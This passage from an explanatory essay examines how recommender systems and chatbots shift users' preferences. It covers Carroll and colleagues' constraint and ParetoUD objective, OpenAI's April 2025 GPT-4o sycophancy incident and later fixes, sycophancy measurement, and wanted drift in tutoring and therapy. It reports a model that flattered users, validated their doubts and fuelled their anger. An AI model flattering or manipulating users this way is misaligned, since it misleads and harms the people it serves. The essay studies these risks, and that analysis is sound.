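Those policies trained on the true simulated users, whereas a company would have only a model of its users learned from old logs. The researchers therefore trained other policies on such a model and tested them on the true simulated users. On the sum of the three kinds of engagement, the penalised policy scored 15.52, nearly as much as when it had trained on the true users, while the unpenalised policy scored only 3.36. An imperfect model was good enough to train a much safer policy, at least with users this simple. However, the method penalises even harmless changes if they lie off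 the trusted path. It also needs logs from varied policies, because a model trained on logs from only one feed has little basis for predicting the effects of another.

A constraint is stricter than a penalty. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues consider maximising reward, as people judge it at each moment, subject to

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

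so that people's states develop exactly as they would have without the system. A path-specific objective stops a system from profiting by a shift, whereas this constraint forbids the shift itself, incidental or not.

Suppose that alternating celebrity stories with political reports in the news app would keep the reader's interest in politics where it would have been without the app. The app would then collect about 91 taps a year instead of 110. That is a moderate loss, but in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues work through, the only optimal policy that meets the constraint is to do nothing. The constraint also rules out leaving people better off than they would have become on their own.

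No experiment could confirm exact equality. With 6,400 people per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.035 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. A workable criterion would set a tolerance, such as 0.1 standard deviations a year, and require the whole interval to lie within it.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that allows influence if every version of the person approves. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ is expected to earn as judged by someone in state $\theta$. The policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

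$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta.$$

Every person the user could become must find the system at least as good as having no system. The *ParetoUD* objective picks a policy that passes this test. No other passing policy is better than the chosen one for one version of the person without being worse for another.

Suppose the reader could become a celebrity fan, who values a celebrity story at 1 and a political report at −1, or a politics fan, who values them the other way round. Both value local news at 0.5 and an empty screen at 0. Showing only local news passes the test. Local news mixed with celebrity stories also passes, as long as celebrity stories make up no more than a third of the total. At exactly a third, the politics fan would be just as happy with an empty screen. The same limit applies to mixing local news with political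 reports. ParetoUD doesn't choose among these mixes, and some of them might still change the reader's preferences. If the app had no local news, no mix that passed would be better than an empty screen.

ParetoUD gives a veto to every version of a person that could be reached, including versions that only the system could create. Bob can't get useful recommendations about vaccines if the conspiracy theorist he might become would hate them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing may often be the only policy that passes, and suggest that this may be a reason to ask whether to build the system at all. The support for ParetoUD so far is theoretical. To use it, a company would have to predict the judgments of future versions of its users, which is harder than surveying its current users.

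### Training against sycophancy

For a chatbot, the equivalent of changing the weights is to stop rewarding answers for agreeing with the user. Developers can easily introduce this reward by accident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

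OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the problem. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the release process included no evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' ratings. It began to withdraw the update within three days of completing the release. This change was strong enough for people to notice over a weekend, but a slightly smaller one might have stayed in place for months.

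OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block launches over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also promised changes to training and to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. These steps are sensible, but they are only commitments. The May 2026 comparison of 54 models found no clear trend towards more or less sycophancy in newer models.

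One way to check a model is to ask it the same question on behalf of people with opposite views and see how much its answers shift toward each person's view. This measures the model's tendency to agree with users, but not how that tendency affects them. To measure the effect, a company would have to assign users to a more or a less agreeable version for months and survey both groups.

Training can also go too far, since the experiments on political attitudes showed that a chatbot that objects to everything also pushes people. Training should aim for agreement that depends on merit, so the chatbot should tell users when they are right. The commercial cost is uncertain because the experiments gave conflicting results on how much agreement users want.

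### Adding independent sources

The remaining remedy is to strengthen the influences that pull the user back, without changing the system. A feed could link alarming videos to the city's crime figures, or a chatbot could refer someone with a medical theory to a doctor. A source that responds to the facts pulls the user back, while one that just takes up some of the user's attention can only slow the drift. A second chatbot with similar training may not even slow it.

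Platforms may not lose much by making recommendations more varied. Sigerson and colleagues cite a YouTube experiment in which more varied recommendations increased the number of people who watched every day, and the increase grew over more than four months. In the longer YouTube trial, however, nudges towards balanced news had no detectable effect on attitudes. There may have been little drift to correct, or people may have watched the balanced news without taking much from it. Users can also skip what is recommended, including those who most need another source.

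### Drift that people want

A year with a good algebra tutor should change a pupil. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main reason for building an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns what a man called Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot keeps serving those early preferences, it will encourage the patterns, even if he would later have come to question them.

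A rule of zero drift would forbid the tutor and allow a chatbot that kept Charlie exactly as he was. It would also penalize a chatbot for correcting people's mistakes. For factual beliefs, distance from the truth is a better measure than distance from what the person originally believed.

An incentive to change the user can also be good for the user. A tutor that is rewarded when its pupil does well on next month's test has such an incentive, so it teaches her. A myopic tutor that scores each reply by how satisfied the pupil is might just give her the answers.

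A better rule would set a separate target for each outcome. The pupil, or her parents, can agree in advance that her algebra should improve. Nobody has agreed that she should become less willing to attempt a problem alone or to ask a teacher, so the company should keep the drift on those outcomes close to zero. The surveys and holdout groups would stay the same, but the developer would have to say beforehand which changes it intends. Any other change would count as a side effect, even if the product was working well.

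Agreement in advance won't settle every case. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a woman who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Her resolve may have weakened for the evening, or she may have thought it over and changed her mind, and the assistant may have contributed to either. It could have asked her at the start how long the instruction should last and who, if anyone, could cancel it early.
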